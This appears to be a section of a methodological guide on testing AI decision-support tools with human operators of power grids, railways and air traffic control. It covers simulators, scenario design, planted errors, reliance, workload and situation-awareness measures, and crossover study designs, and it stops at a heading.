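The London Area Control Centre handles aircraft flying en route over much of England and Wales. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin of this airspace, a simulation that draws on data from the real system. The twin contains records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 and can also take in live traffic. Testers choose one or more of the 32 sectors to simulate, and aircraft outside those sectors follow their real tracks. When a flight enters a simulated sector, an AI or a human controller takes charge of it.

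The twin is probabilistic, so the same instruction doesn't always lead to the same flight path. Two aircraft of one type may climb at different rates because of their weight or their airline's habits. The researchers trained the model on recorded flights to reproduce this spread. The AI receives a forecast of the wind but not its actual values, and a simulated pilot can respond late or misunderstand an instruction. Pepper and colleagues write that BlueSky and other existing simulators don't combine this kind of uncertainty with operational data and interfaces for both AI agents and controllers.

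Controllers work with a radar display, electronic flight strips and an action panel modelled on their own equipment. They can watch an AI agent direct traffic and, if the agent supplies its planned manoeuvres, inspect those too. They can take over a single aircraft, or replay the whole session afterwards. Replay is particularly useful for investigating a disagreement, because a controller who would have turned an aircraft earlier can go back to that moment and see what the agent was planning.

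The researchers compared the simulated aircraft with real ones. For descending Boeing 737-800s over one week, the twin's predicted rate of descent was off by 566 feet per minute on average, compared with 1,009 for BADA, a widely used aircraft performance model. They also reproduced 31 exercises from a course for trainee controllers at NATS, the UK's main air traffic service. In every exercise, the average position error stayed below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically. Instructors had suggested these limits to keep the conflicts between aircraft essentially unchanged. The average can stay within them even if one aircraft is badly placed at the critical moment, so anyone reusing an exercise should check the aircraft that its difficulty depends on.

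The twin covers only en route traffic in detail, and testers have to set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand. The replayed traffic also can't respond to what happens in the simulated sector. If the AI sends six aircraft at once into the next sector, no controller there will object. Testers can fix this by putting human controllers in charge of the neighbouring sectors, which the twin allows, but then they need more controllers.

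### Licensed operators, trainees and students

| | Licensed operators | Trainees | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | A few, for a day or two, between shifts | A class at a time, if the course has room | Dozens, often for several sessions |
| Skill | Full, including rare events and local knowledge | Sound basics, little experience of trouble | Only what the testers teach them |
| Habits | Strong, and formed with today's tools | Fresh from the textbook | None from the control room |
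| Best use | Validation | Tests of basic tasks, repeated runs | Finding interface faults, comparing early designs |

Trainees can supply far more data than the table might suggest. Pepper and colleagues checked their twin using 32 runs of each exercise, all by trainees on the college's simulator. Few control rooms could release 32 licensed controllers to work through the same half-hour exercise.

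How well results from students carry over to operators depends on the question. If students can't find the button that rejects a recommendation, operators will probably struggle too. But the rate at which students accept wrong advice predicts little about operators, since students may accept it only because they can't judge it. Licensed operators may make the opposite mistake and reject a good remedy because nobody in their control room does it that way. A test with students could therefore exaggerate over-reliance and miss under-reliance. Running four or five licensed operators through the same scenarios is a cheap check that can reveal a large difference between the groups, though it can't prove that they behave alike.

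A licensed operator's expertise also applies less well to an unfamiliar grid. Operators of a real grid remember which substations help with which overloads, but they have no such memories of the invented grids in Grid2Op. To test expertise, developers need either to use the operators' own grid or to give them enough practice on an invented one to develop some expertise.

### Training, and operators who helped with the design

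Operators come to a test with years of practice on today's tools and perhaps an hour on the AI. Unless the operators are properly trained first, the testers will mostly measure that difference. It is better to train each operator until they complete, say, three practice scenarios in a row without an error in using the interface than to set a fixed number of hours, because people learn at different speeds. Operators should also get a refresher on the baseline tools.

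The practice scenarios should include some wrong advice. If all the advice is correct, operators learn that checking it is pointless, and the test then measures the effect of that lesson. Testers should explain what kinds of mistakes the AI makes, as they would before real use, but not how many to expect in the test. Students need much more preparation because they must learn the job before they learn to use the AI. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the basic course for new controllers at NATS takes five months.

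Operators who helped to design a tool make poor participants in a test of it. They need less training than other operators because they already know its vocabulary and where to look. They may also have asked for the function under test and want the tool to succeed. In the InteractiveAI workshops, the same operators commented on the first sketches and later on the near-finished screens. That is good design practice, but their approval can't show that a colleague who first sees the tool in a training session will manage equally well. Testers can still ask these operators to try out scenarios and write down acceptable remedies before the test, provided the operators tell the participants nothing.

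The same caution applies to judges. One of the AI agents that Carvell and colleagues tested follows rules drawn partly from discussions with instructors, and instructors also rate the agents' performance. An instructor could easily think well of an agent that controls traffic the way they teach it. At least some of the judges should have had no part in the design, and ideally none should know whether they are watching a person or an AI.

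### Building a scenario set

Testers start with the records of past shifts and a list of the conditions the test claim covers. They can take routine hours almost unchanged from the records. For high load, they can choose the busiest hours or raise demand until experienced operators call the result hard but realistic. They usually need to script rare events, such as losing two lines in one storm, because there are too few real cases.

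Suppose each operator works through ten one-hour scenarios, five with the adviser and five with today's tools. Each half could contain two routine hours, two with high load and one rare event. The halves must be equally difficult, but operators must not recognise the same problems in both, so the testers can move a problem to another part of the grid while keeping its structure. Rare events are much more frequent in this set than in normal operation, so an average over all ten hours would not predict performance in an ordinary year. The testers should report the results for each kind of hour separately.

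For every scenario, two experienced operators who will not take part should write down the acceptable remedies and the last time to decide on each one, then check them in the simulator. A pilot run with another operator often reveals a remedy they missed. The testers then fix the set of scenarios and keep it secret. NATS gives its trainees about 30 practice exercises and keeps the examination exercises hidden, and Carvell and colleagues kept the same separation for AI agents. Secrecy also matters when the AI learns, because if developers tune it on the test scenarios, the results won't hold elsewhere.

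### Disturbances and planted errors

Testers can disturb the network itself or the information about it. In Grid2Op, planned maintenance is visible in advance, while the "hazards" described in its tutorial disconnect lines without warning. An opponent program can also choose lines to attack, for example once a day for four hours. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* explains that this program has a limited budget because it could otherwise make success impossible by cutting every line to a consumer. An operator test needs a similar limit, since nobody learns much from a scenario that no operator can win.

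*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) disturbs only the data the AI receives and leaves the simulated grid unchanged. It uses three programs called perturbation agents. The first imitates ordinary faults. At each five-minute step it may pick a measurement of production, consumption or line flow, which it either sets to zero (with a probability of 20%) or multiplies by a random factor. The fault lasts about 30 minutes on average. The other two imitate attackers and mostly keep their changes within 10%, which the control room's own data checks may not detect. One alters the data at every step, while the other learns when an attack would do the most damage.

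The researchers designed these agents for testing an AI alone, where random faults over thousands of runs are an advantage. With only ten operators, random faults would make the test much harder for some than for others. Testers can run the agents beforehand, without operators, to find faults that make the AI recommend something plausible but wrong. Tjhay and colleagues provide a useful measure for this search, the share of disturbances to each measurement that change the AI's action. The testers then record the best of these cases and replay them identically for every operator.

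They also have to decide what the operator's own screens show. If only the AI's copy of a measurement is false, an attentive operator can discover the error by comparing it with the screens. If a broken sensor feeds both the AI and the screens, the operator may have no way of knowing, and missing the error is little evidence of inattention. Both situations occur in practice, but their results shouldn't be averaged together.

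Some AI errors are easier to plant directly, by replacing the AI's output with a prepared message at a chosen moment. The message may contain a wrong remedy, preferably one that the AI has recommended in the past, or it may contain the right remedy but arrive after the deadline for deciding. The experimenters can also withhold the message, so that the operator has to notice the overload without an alert. These cases must be mixed with plenty of correct recommendations, including some that look odd, because otherwise an operator could score perfectly by rejecting everything unusual.

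If ten operators each receive ten recommendations and one in five is wrong, the test includes only 20 wrong recommendations. If the operators caught 18 of them, the observed rate would be 90%, but that result would still be compatible with a true rate of 70%. A higher share of errors would provide more data, but it would also make the operators more suspicious than they would be at work. Adding sessions or operators is a better solution where the control room can spare the staff and time.

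### One hour on the grid

The following invented scenario tests AI-assisted control on a simulator that uses Grid2Op's five-minute steps and its rule that a line disconnects after three readings in a row above 100%. Switching takes effect at the next step, and cutting wind power takes ten minutes.

| Minute | On the grid | From the adviser | What the testers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evening peak with rising wind; line A at 82% of its limit, line B at 76% | Nothing | Whether the operator checks the forecast |
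| 5 | Line E will exceed 100% from minute 20 | Alert and a correct recommendation to switch at substation S | Whether the operator chooses a working remedy by minute 25 |
| 15 | No change | A fault in its data link begins; it receives 60% of the true flow on line B | Nothing yet; the operator's own screens remain correct |
| 20 | A storm disconnects line F; line A rises to 97% and line B to 93% | Alert that line A will reach 104% at minute 30 | Whether the operator also looks at line B |
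| 25 | Lines A and B unchanged | A wrong recommendation to switch at substation T, moving power from line A to line B; it predicts 75% on line B, but the true result would be 112% | Whether the operator checks line B or simulates the switching before acting |
| 30 | Line A passes 100% unless the operator has relieved it | The same recommendation | Whether the operator orders a cut in wind power, which would be too late after this minute |
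| 40 | Line A or line B disconnects if the operator has found no working remedy | Nothing | The outcome, and the wind energy lost |
| 45 | Line G will exceed 100% from minute 50 | The data link recovers; a correct recommendation to switch at substation U | Whether the operator now rejects good advice |
| 55 | Last time to decide on line G | The same recommendation | The time and content of the decision |
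| 60 | End | End | The operator's account of what happened |

The critical moment comes at minute 25, when the adviser's data put line B at 56% but the operator's screen shows 93%. Sending more power through the line looks sensible based on the adviser's figure. An operator who compares the two figures, or simulates the switching with the control room's own data, will see that line B can't take the load. The operator can then cut wind power instead.

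An operator who follows the advice will see line B at 112% at minute 30. They can't switch back yet because the waiting time for substation T has not passed, but they can still keep the line connected by cutting wind power immediately. The testers record this as a recovery, not as a caught error, because the operator acted on the advice first. If the operator does nothing, line B disconnects at minute 40 and its power shifts back to line A, with line F already out of service.

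In the baseline version, the same problems occur elsewhere on the grid and there is no adviser. If operators with today's tools nearly always cut wind power in time, while those with the adviser often switch at substation T, the wrong advice has made them perform worse than they would have without it. Two further versions keep the storm but change the error. In one, the adviser gives no alert for line A. In the other, it correctly recommends cutting wind power, but only at minute 35, when the operator has to realise that the advice is right but too late to help.

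## Measuring effectiveness, safety and the operator's state

After an hour like the one in the storm scenario, testers have a log of every line, switch and message, completed questionnaires and perhaps a heart trace. They have to work out from these whether the network was safe, whether the operator used the AI well, and whether the operator still understood the situation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues found that people in grids, railways and air traffic judge decisions by similar criteria, such as whether an assistant is relevant and deserves trust, but that the effects of those decisions differ between domains. Testers can therefore use almost the same workload questionnaire for a grid and a railway, but they have to adapt the measures of safety and performance to each.

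### Outcomes on the network

For a grid, the basic measure is how long each line carries more than its permitted current, and by how much. Multiplying the two gives a single total, but this can hide a short, severe overload. A line at 105% for ten minutes and a line at 125% for two minutes both total 50 "percent-minutes", although the second line may disconnect sooner. Testers should therefore report the highest load alongside the total.

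A grid can also be insecure when no line is overloaded. Operators normally try to keep it in a state that would survive the loss of any one line or power station, which engineers call N-1 security. Testers count the minutes in which a single loss would cause an overload, and any breach of voltage limits. They also need to record the cost of the operator's remedies, because an operator could avoid nearly every violation by shutting down wind farms whenever a problem seemed possible.

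Research on AI agents often measures performance by survival time, the length of time the simulated grid keeps running. *Blackout Mitigation via Physics-guided RL* (2024) describes an agent that tries to maximise survival time by monitoring how close each line is to its limit. This measure suits an AI that runs through long simulated episodes. In a one-hour session, nearly every trained operator will keep the grid running, so survival time can't distinguish good performance from poor.

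Railway testers usually add up the minutes by which trains arrive late. They also need to count deadlocks separately, in which trains block one another and none can proceed, because a deadlocked train never arrives and so has no arrival delay. If eight trains arrive three minutes late and two never arrive, the average delay of the trains that arrived is three minutes, which looks better than a run in which all ten arrive five minutes late.

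In air traffic control, the main safety measure is the loss of separation. Controllers commonly have to keep en-route aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and a loss occurs when two aircraft are inside both limits at once. Trained controllers rarely let this happen, so testers also record how close each pair came and how early the controller resolved the conflict. They measure flight efficiency by the extra distance, time or fuel compared with the planned route. Leyli-abadi and colleagues point out that separation distances limit how much traffic fits into the airspace, but that the main constraint is how much controllers can monitor. If an AI gets more aircraft through a sector, testers still have to find out whether the sector's controller could keep up that pace for a whole shift.

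### Recovery after a disturbance

Tjhay and colleagues study recovery by comparing an AI agent's reward in a disturbed episode with its reward in an undisturbed one. The reward is the score the agent was trained to increase. The gap between the two reward curves widens as performance degrades and narrows as the agent recovers, so it shows both how far performance fell and how long it took to recover.

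At some steps on these curves, the disturbed agent earned more than the undisturbed one because it was making up for earlier losses. Under one of the simulated attackers, its reward per action exceeded 120% of the undisturbed value, which the researchers interpret as resilience. But reward per action also rises if an agent earns slightly less while acting much less often. It may even recover while a line is still overloaded, depending on what the developers included in the reward.

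Operators remember a storm they have already worked through, so testers can define recovery by a fixed target instead of comparing two runs of the same storm. The target might be that every line stays below 95% of its rating for at least 15 minutes. Suppose a line rises to 112% after a disturbance, falls to 94% by minute 15, climbs to 101% at minute 25 and stays at 90% from minute 30. Recovery took 30 minutes by this definition, but testers who stopped the clock when the line first fell below 95% would have reported 15.

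### Last time to decide

Testers can calculate the last time to decide for each remedy from the moment its effect is needed (the deadline) and the time it takes to work (the lead time):

last time to decide = deadline − lead time

If a line will trip (disconnect automatically) after 15 minutes and the remedy takes 6 minutes to work, the operator must decide by minute 9. An operator who decides at minute 11 may think they are on time because the line is still connected, but the remedy will take effect at minute 17, two minutes after the trip.

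The lead time runs from the decision to its effect. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes grid operators who give switching instructions by telephone, so an unanswered call uses up part of the six minutes. If the remedy takes between five and eight minutes, a cautious tester would set the last time to decide at minute 7. Advice must come before the last time to decide, so with a lead time of six minutes, an operator who needs three minutes to check a recommendation must receive it by minute 6.

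Testers can calculate a decision margin by subtracting the time of the actual decision from the last time to decide. If the last time to decide is minute 9, the margin is +2 minutes for a decision at minute 7 and −2 for one at minute 11. They must calculate it for the remedy the operator chose, because a different remedy with a lead time of two minutes would still have worked at minute 11. They should also count the negative margins instead of relying on the average. Margins of +8, +7 and −1 average almost +5, although one of the three decisions came too late.

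### Acceptance, over-reliance and under-reliance

A log of accepted and rejected advice yields three rates:

acceptance = accepted advisories ÷ all advisories

over-reliance = accepted wrong advisories ÷ all wrong advisories

under-reliance = rejected right advisories ÷ all right advisories

Suppose an operator receives 40 advisories, of which 32 are right and 8 are wrong.

| | Right advice | Wrong advice | Total |
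|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Rejected | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 32 | 8 | 40 |

The operator accepted 35 of the 40 advisories (87.5%), which seems reasonable for an adviser that is usually right. Under-reliance is low, since the operator rejected only 2 of the 32 correct advisories (about 6%). But the operator also accepted 5 of the 8 wrong ones, so over-reliance is 62.5%. This can't be worked out from the acceptance rate, because an operator who accepts 35 of these advisories could have accepted anywhere from three to eight of the wrong ones, which is an over-reliance of 37.5% to 100%.

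Operators may accept wrong advice because they can't distinguish it from right advice, or because they tend to say yes when in doubt. A catalogue of measures for aviation, SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), points to signal detection theory, which separates these causes. Its measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted),

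where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In the example, d′ = 1.53 − 0.32, or about 1.2. An operator who accepted right and wrong advice equally often would score 0, so this operator can tell them apart to some extent. The measure of bias, c, is minus half the sum of the same two numbers, here about −0.9, and a negative value means a tendency to accept. Teaching the operator what the AI's errors look like might raise d′, while a rule that every switching must first go through the simulator might reduce the bias. Eight wrong advisories are too few for a precise value, however, and the formula fails if an operator accepts all of them or none.

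The rates also need a baseline, since some operators would have chosen the wrong remedy without any advice. The order of events matters too, because an operator who rejects a good recommendation at minute 45 may be reacting to the bad one at minute 25. SafeTeam warns that operators who notice wrong recommendations may trust the system less, and that workload and emotions also affect acceptance.

Some tools give advice that operators can't simply accept or reject. The grid tool GridOptions, for example, presents evidence for and against a range of options. For such tools, testers can count how often operators choose an option that independent experts have ruled out. A missed alert also counts as wrong advice, and an operator who does nothing has accepted it. Under directive autonomy, the AI acts without waiting for acceptance, so over-reliance is the share of wrong AI actions that the operator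 fails to correct in time, and under-reliance is the share of right AI actions that the operator blocks or reverses.

### Workload, usability and trust questionnaires

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Immediately after a scenario, operators rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. In the original version, each scale runs from 0 to 100. The operators then choose, from each possible pair of these six items, the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an item, from zero to five, becomes its weight. Many testers skip the weighting and use the plain average of the six ratings.

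The choice can make a large difference. Take these invented ratings from one operator:

| Item | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Performance (high means poor) | 30 | 2 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The plain average is 45 and the weighted average is 63. Physical demand is low in almost any control room, so it lowers the plain average without adding useful information. Operators can also misread the performance scale because it runs from good to poor. An operator who marks a successful hour at the high end raises their workload score by mistake.

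A single rating for an hour also combines calm and frantic periods, so an operator with fifty quiet minutes and ten frantic ones may report a moderate workload that they never experienced. Testers could ask more often, but SafeTeam notes that this interrupts the task. Individuals use the scales differently, so it is safer to compare one operator's ratings under two conditions than to compare two operators. Scores can also reach the bottom of the scale, as they did for the three operators who rated GridOptions at 0, which leaves no room for a later version to score better.

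The System Usability Scale consists of ten statements, five positive (such as that the system is easy to use) and five negative (such as that it is needlessly complex). Users rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Testers subtract 1 from each rating of a positive statement and subtract each rating of a negative statement from 5, then add up the results and multiply the total by 2.5. This gives a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. Someone who strongly agrees with all ten statements scores 50. None of the statements covers whether the system's advice was right, so an easy-to-use interface with a large "apply" button can score very well even if it also makes a wrong remedy easier to carry out.

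Trust questionnaires vary in length. SafeTeam lists one with 25 items, which cover the system's perceived reliability, competence and understandability, along with the user's faith in it and attachment to it. The shortest use a single rating from 0 to 100 after each recommendation. Another scale, which operators complete before the session, measures how readily they trust machines in general. It helps testers tell whether an operator's trust comes from that general tendency or from the AI's behavior.

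A high trust score is good only if the AI is trustworthy. Averaging answers about different aspects of trust into one score can also mislead, since an operator may find the AI easy to understand but know from experience that it is often wrong. Repeated ratings are more informative because they show whether trust falls after a planted error and recovers after a run of good advice. But asking for a rating every few minutes also prompts operators to think about whether the AI is reliable, and they would get no such prompts on a real night shift.

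### Questions about the situation

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Testers freeze the simulation at moments the operator can't predict, blank the screens and ask what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In the storm scenario they might ask for the load on line B, which line would overload if line A failed, and whether any line will pass its limit within ten minutes. Experts decide the correct answers and how much error to allow. At minute 25 the true load on line B is 93%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, an answer of 90% would be correct, while 56% would show that the operator had adopted the adviser's false figure.

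Testers normally report the percentage of correct answers to each question. SafeTeam notes that many researchers merge these percentages into one total, which can hide that an operator knows every current value but doesn't see the next overload coming. SAGAT also depends on memory. Operators who don't remember a load but know where to find it lose points, though forgetting it would hardly matter at work. The questions can also give hints. Asking about line B just before the wrong recommendation would make the error easier to spot, so testers should ask after the decision or in a separate run.

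Testers can avoid freezing the simulation by using real-time probes. A colleague asks the operator a question, perhaps by telephone, while the simulation continues and the screens stay visible. Testers record whether the answer is right and how long it takes, assuming that a well-informed operator knows it or can find it quickly. But an operator may also answer slowly because they sensibly dealt with an alarm first. Some testers therefore ask whether the operator is ready before asking the question, and time the two responses separately. They treat a long wait before "ready" as a sign of high workload. Answering probes adds to the operator's work, so they are least suitable during the busiest minutes, when testers would most like to know what the operator understands.

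Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, describes a simpler method from the control room laboratory at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. During simulator training for four electricity companies, a trainer periodically asked the operators what had changed, what state the system was in and what they expected next, and rated their answers from 1 to 5. The operators also talked about operating limits, strategies and backup plans, and Fallon concluded that situation awareness alone did not capture their thinking. An operator may describe a problem accurately without knowing what to do about it. These ratings depend on the trainer's judgement, so a study comparing two conditions should have a second person rate the answers without knowing which condition they came from.

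Fallon also proposes to score the displays that operators open after an event, such as the failure of a generator, against an ideal sequence:

content accuracy = TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN)

order accuracy = L ÷ K

TP and K are both the number of displays that appear in both sequences. FP is the number of unnecessary displays the operator opened, and FN the number of necessary ones the operator missed. L is the length of the longest series of displays that both sequences contain in the same order. Suppose the ideal sequence is alarms, network diagram, generation, voltage, and an operator opens alarms, generation, network diagram, weather. Content accuracy is 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 1), or 60%, and order accuracy is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%.

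This method doesn't interrupt anyone, but a log doesn't record whether the operator read a display after opening it. Order accuracy means little by itself, since an operator who opens only the alarms scores 100%. Experts may also disagree about the ideal sequence, and an operator who follows a different but equally good one then loses points.

### Eye, heart and brain signals

Physiological signals are continuous, so they can show a difficult minute that a questionnaire misses. Because they measure the body, testers still have to infer the operator's state of mind.

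| Signal | What testers record | Usual interpretation | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Where the gaze rests, for how long, and pupil size | Attention to a display, or checking of the AI | Operators can look without taking anything in; a long gaze may mean interest or confusion; pupils react to light |
| Electrocardiogram (ECG) | Heart rate and the variation between beats | Less variation suggests more effort or stress | Speech, movement and breathing also change it |
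| Electroencephalogram (EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp | Mental load, fatigue or engagement | Blinks and muscle movements disturb the signal |
| Near-infrared spectroscopy | Blood oxygen in the outer layers of the brain | More oxygenated blood at the front of the brain under high load | Blood flow responds seconds after the event |

SafeTeam advises against interpreting any of these alone, because a rise in arousal may come from stress, engagement or surprise. If the heart signal changes at minute 20 of the storm scenario, testers should check whether the operator also missed a probe, stopped looking at line B or reported time pressure afterwards. Sensors can also change operators' behaviour by reminding them that someone is watching.

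AI4REALNET is developing a Human Assessment Module that would estimate an operator's cognitive performance and classify their stress from an electrocardiogram recorded while they work, using models fitted to that individual. These estimates should help the system set the AI's level of autonomy without asking the operator anything. The developers believe this will increase trust and acceptance, but it could just as easily reduce them, since some operators may resent a system that takes work away from them based on their heart signal.

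The module also complicates the test because it would be part of the system being tested. If it detects stress and gives the AI more to do, the operator's heart signal may settle because the problem is under control, or because the operator has stopped following it. Testers can't tell which from the heart signal alone, so they also need probes and decision logs. They should also record how often the module reduces the role of an operator who was tense but coping well.

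### Timelines of who perceives, decides and acts

In *A framework for describing interaction*, Lundberg and Johansson (2020) developed the Joint Control Framework to describe how people and machines share control over time. An analyst marks three kinds of event on a timeline: perception points, where someone takes in information; decision points; and action points, where someone can affect the process. The timeline has six parallel lines, one for each level of abstraction. The bottom line is for physical objects, such as a circuit breaker. The next four, from lowest to highest, are for the details of carrying out a plan, general plans, trade-offs between values, and overall goals. The top line is for the "frame", the operator's idea of what kind of situation this is.

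In one of their examples, a controller in an airport tower reads an aircraft's position from the radar, on the lowest level, and concludes that the aircraft is ready to land, on the highest. The controller then checks the wind, scans the runway and gives permission to land. All the information comes from the lowest level, and the controller has to work out what it means. In their other example, a design for managing drones over a city, the operator sees a heat map of congestion and sets a limit, and the automation then reduces the number of flights. The operator perceives, decides and acts on the level of values. This is convenient, but an operator who doubts the map has to trace it back to individual drones.

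The method suits the storm scenario, in which the adviser's recommendation is wrong. The adviser offers a finished plan, but the mistake is in a single reading on the lowest level. A timeline would show whether the operator went down to that level and looked at line B before switching. It would therefore distinguish an operator who rejected the advice after checking from one who rejected it on a hunch, which the acceptance rate cannot do.

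Viebahn and colleagues derived two scores from such timelines for GridOptions. They recorded operators using the tool freely and described the operators' work as a pattern of 20 steps, from deciding to analyse the next day's congestion to inspecting individual switching actions. The "design accuracy" score measures how closely the operators' behaviour matches what the designers expected, and the "consistency" score measures how similarly the operators behave. The operators sometimes skipped the last two steps because they already knew which switching actions were necessary.

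High scores mean that people use the tool as its designers intended, which is useful for finding a confusing screen, but they don't show that the operators are safe. If the designers expect operators to read the alert, open the recommendation and accept it, an operator who stops to run an extra simulation lowers the score, even when that simulation prevents an outage. Analysts also can't observe an operator's decisions directly, so they have to infer them from behaviour or ask about them afterwards. Lundberg and Johansson acknowledge that they had not measured how much effort the method takes or tried it in a complete design cycle, and that long episodes may need special software.

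### AI4REALNET's evaluation protocol

In 2020, Marot and colleagues wrote that no standard protocol existed for testing AI assistants for grid operators, and suggested evaluating them step by step on increasingly difficult tasks. The AI4REALNET project has tried to provide a single standard protocol for three infrastructures, with 62 indicators, 12 scenarios and two validation campaigns.

CORDIS describes the protocol as covering technical, ethical and socio-technical aspects. For planning a test, it is more useful to sort the subjects of the indicators by whether they need people:

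| What the indicators cover | Do they need people? |
|---|---|
| Reliability, efficiency, adaptability and scalability of the AI | No, the AI can run alone in a simulator |
| Robustness to simulated faults and cyberattacks, and recovery afterwards | Not for the AI's own recovery, but the joint recovery of operator and AI needs operators |
| Workload, trust, usability and collaboration | Yes, in sessions on the InteractiveAI platform |
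| Co-learning, autonomy and long-term effects | Yes, and over repeated sessions |

The first two rows are by far the easiest to fill, because a computer can run thousands of episodes overnight, while one operator provides a few hours of data. An evaluation could therefore report precise results for most of its indicators and still contain very little evidence about operators. Efficiency is in the first row, but testers should measure it again with people, because what matters in a control room is how efficiently the operator and the AI work together.

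The 12 scenarios average two for each of the six use cases, so testers will need several versions of each scenario to cover quiet hours, heavy load and rare faults. With two campaigns, the developers can correct problems after the first and repeat the measurements. If the same operators take part in both, some of the improvement will come from practice. Including a few new operators in the second campaign would help testers estimate how much.

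### When the measures disagree

Suppose that with an AI adviser, operators' workload score falls from 60 to 40, they decide four minutes sooner and their trust rises. But they correctly answer only 60% of questions about what will happen next, down from 80%. Together, these results suggest that operators have stopped thinking ahead and are letting the adviser do it, even though the workload score alone suggests relief. Testers can check this by looking at how operators responded to the adviser's wrong recommendations. If operators accepted most of these within seconds, they probably saved time by checking less.

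Preference and performance can also conflict. SafeTeam cites a 2007 study by Inagaki and colleagues in which drivers preferred collision warnings to automatic intervention, although they performed better with the intervention. Operators may likewise reject a useful tool or praise one that worsens their performance. Their opinion still matters, because a company running a network can't get much benefit from a tool that its staff avoid.

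It is tempting to settle such conflicts by averaging everything into one score. In this invented example, all four measures run from 0 to 100 and higher is better:

| Measure | Today's tools | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overloads relieved in time (%) | 92 | 85 |
| Renewable energy kept (score) | 60 | 80 |
| Low workload (100 minus NASA-TLX) | 50 | 70 |
| Usability | 65 | 85 |
| Average | 67 | 80 |

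The average rises by 13 points, while the share of overloads that operators relieve too late rises from 8% to 15%. In a control room with 200 forecast overloads a year, that means 14 more relieved too late each year.

Giving safety more weight doesn't reliably solve the problem. With the other three measures weighted equally, safety would have to make up more than 74% of the score before the AI came out worse than today's tools. That figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the testers gave 0 points for relieving 80% of overloads in time and 100 points for relieving all of them, the same actions by the operators would earn safety scores of 60 for today's tools and 25 for the AI, and a safety weight of just over 36% would be enough to make the AI come out worse.

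Safety measures shouldn't be averaged together, because nine hours without incident don't make up for a blackout in the tenth. Testers can list each serious event with its cause and apply the safety threshold before they look at anything else. They can then use a combined score for comfort and efficiency, with little risk, to choose between the designs that pass.

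## Comparing conditions with few operators

A company that runs a network can rarely spare more than a few operators for a test. In a paper for the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2016), Nathan Lau writes that operating crews are always in demand for other work, and that this is unlikely to change. The experts who build scenarios and rate performance are also short of time. Testers therefore have to learn as much as they can from each operator without drawing conclusions that a small group can't support.

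### Each operator in both conditions

If four operators use the AI and four others use today's tools, the result may mostly reflect which group had the faster people. In a crossover design, each operator works in both conditions and testers compare that operator's two results. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that this halves the number of participants needed, and reduces it further because one person's results usually vary less than those of different people. If r is the correlation between operators' results in the two conditions,

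operators needed in a crossover = operators needed in two separate groups × (1 − r) ÷ 2.

With r = 0.6, eight operators in a crossover give the same precision as 40 operators split into two groups.

The drawback is that operators learn between sessions. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) describes a test at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory with one participant and seven grid scenarios. The participant worked through each scenario with and without ACAT, an AI that recommends remedies, but never did the same scenario twice in one day. Completion times still fell by 59% to 68% when the participant repeated three scenarios without the AI. In one run with the AI, the participant solved the problem from memory in no measurable time. The participant was on average 4% faster with the AI across all seven scenarios, but 17% slower with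 it when the scenario solved from memory is excluded.

Matched scenarios prevent operators from reusing a remembered answer, but operators still get better at the task with practice. Testers can cancel this practice effect by having half the operators start with the AI and the other half with today's tools. Suppose the AI saves two minutes per decision and practice saves three minutes in the second session. Operators who use the AI second appear to gain five minutes from it, and those who use it first appear to lose one. Averaging the two groups gives the AI's true effect of two minutes, whereas the testers would have reported five if everyone had used the AI second.

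Carry-over is harder to deal with because it depends on which condition came first. In the same example, operators might learn a new remedy from the AI that saves them two minutes when they go back to today's tools. The AI would then appear to slow down those who used it first by three minutes, and the average saving would drop to one minute. Carry-over can also make the AI look better than it is, if operators who have relied on it for a day check less carefully once it is gone.

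Medical researchers leave a "washout period" between treatments so that the first can wear off. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* advises using a crossover only if the treatment's effect disappears soon after it stops, but a break between sessions won't make an operator forget a good remedy. As a check, testers can compare the first sessions alone, which have no carry-over, though this leaves only four operators in each condition. If they expect strong carry-over, separate groups are safer. Co-learning needs separate groups in any case, because it is meant to have a lasting effect on the operator.

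### A schedule for eight operators

This schedule balances the order of the conditions and the two matched scenario sets, A and B:

| Operators | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Today's tools, set A | AI, set B |
| 3 and 4 | AI, set A | Today's tools, set B |
| 5 and 6 | Today's tools, set B | AI, set A |
| 7 and 8 | AI, set B | Today's tools, set A |

Each condition comes first for four operators, and each set appears four times with each condition. If set B is harder than set A, it affects both conditions equally. The testers draw lots to assign operators to rows, so that they can't give the AI to the most enthusiastic people first. They should also vary the order of scenarios within each set. O'Hara and Wachtel, in *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, warn against always presenting the easy scenarios first.

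With only two operators in each row, the design becomes unbalanced if one of them falls ill. Training a reserve operator who can take over any row is worthwhile.

### What eight operators can establish

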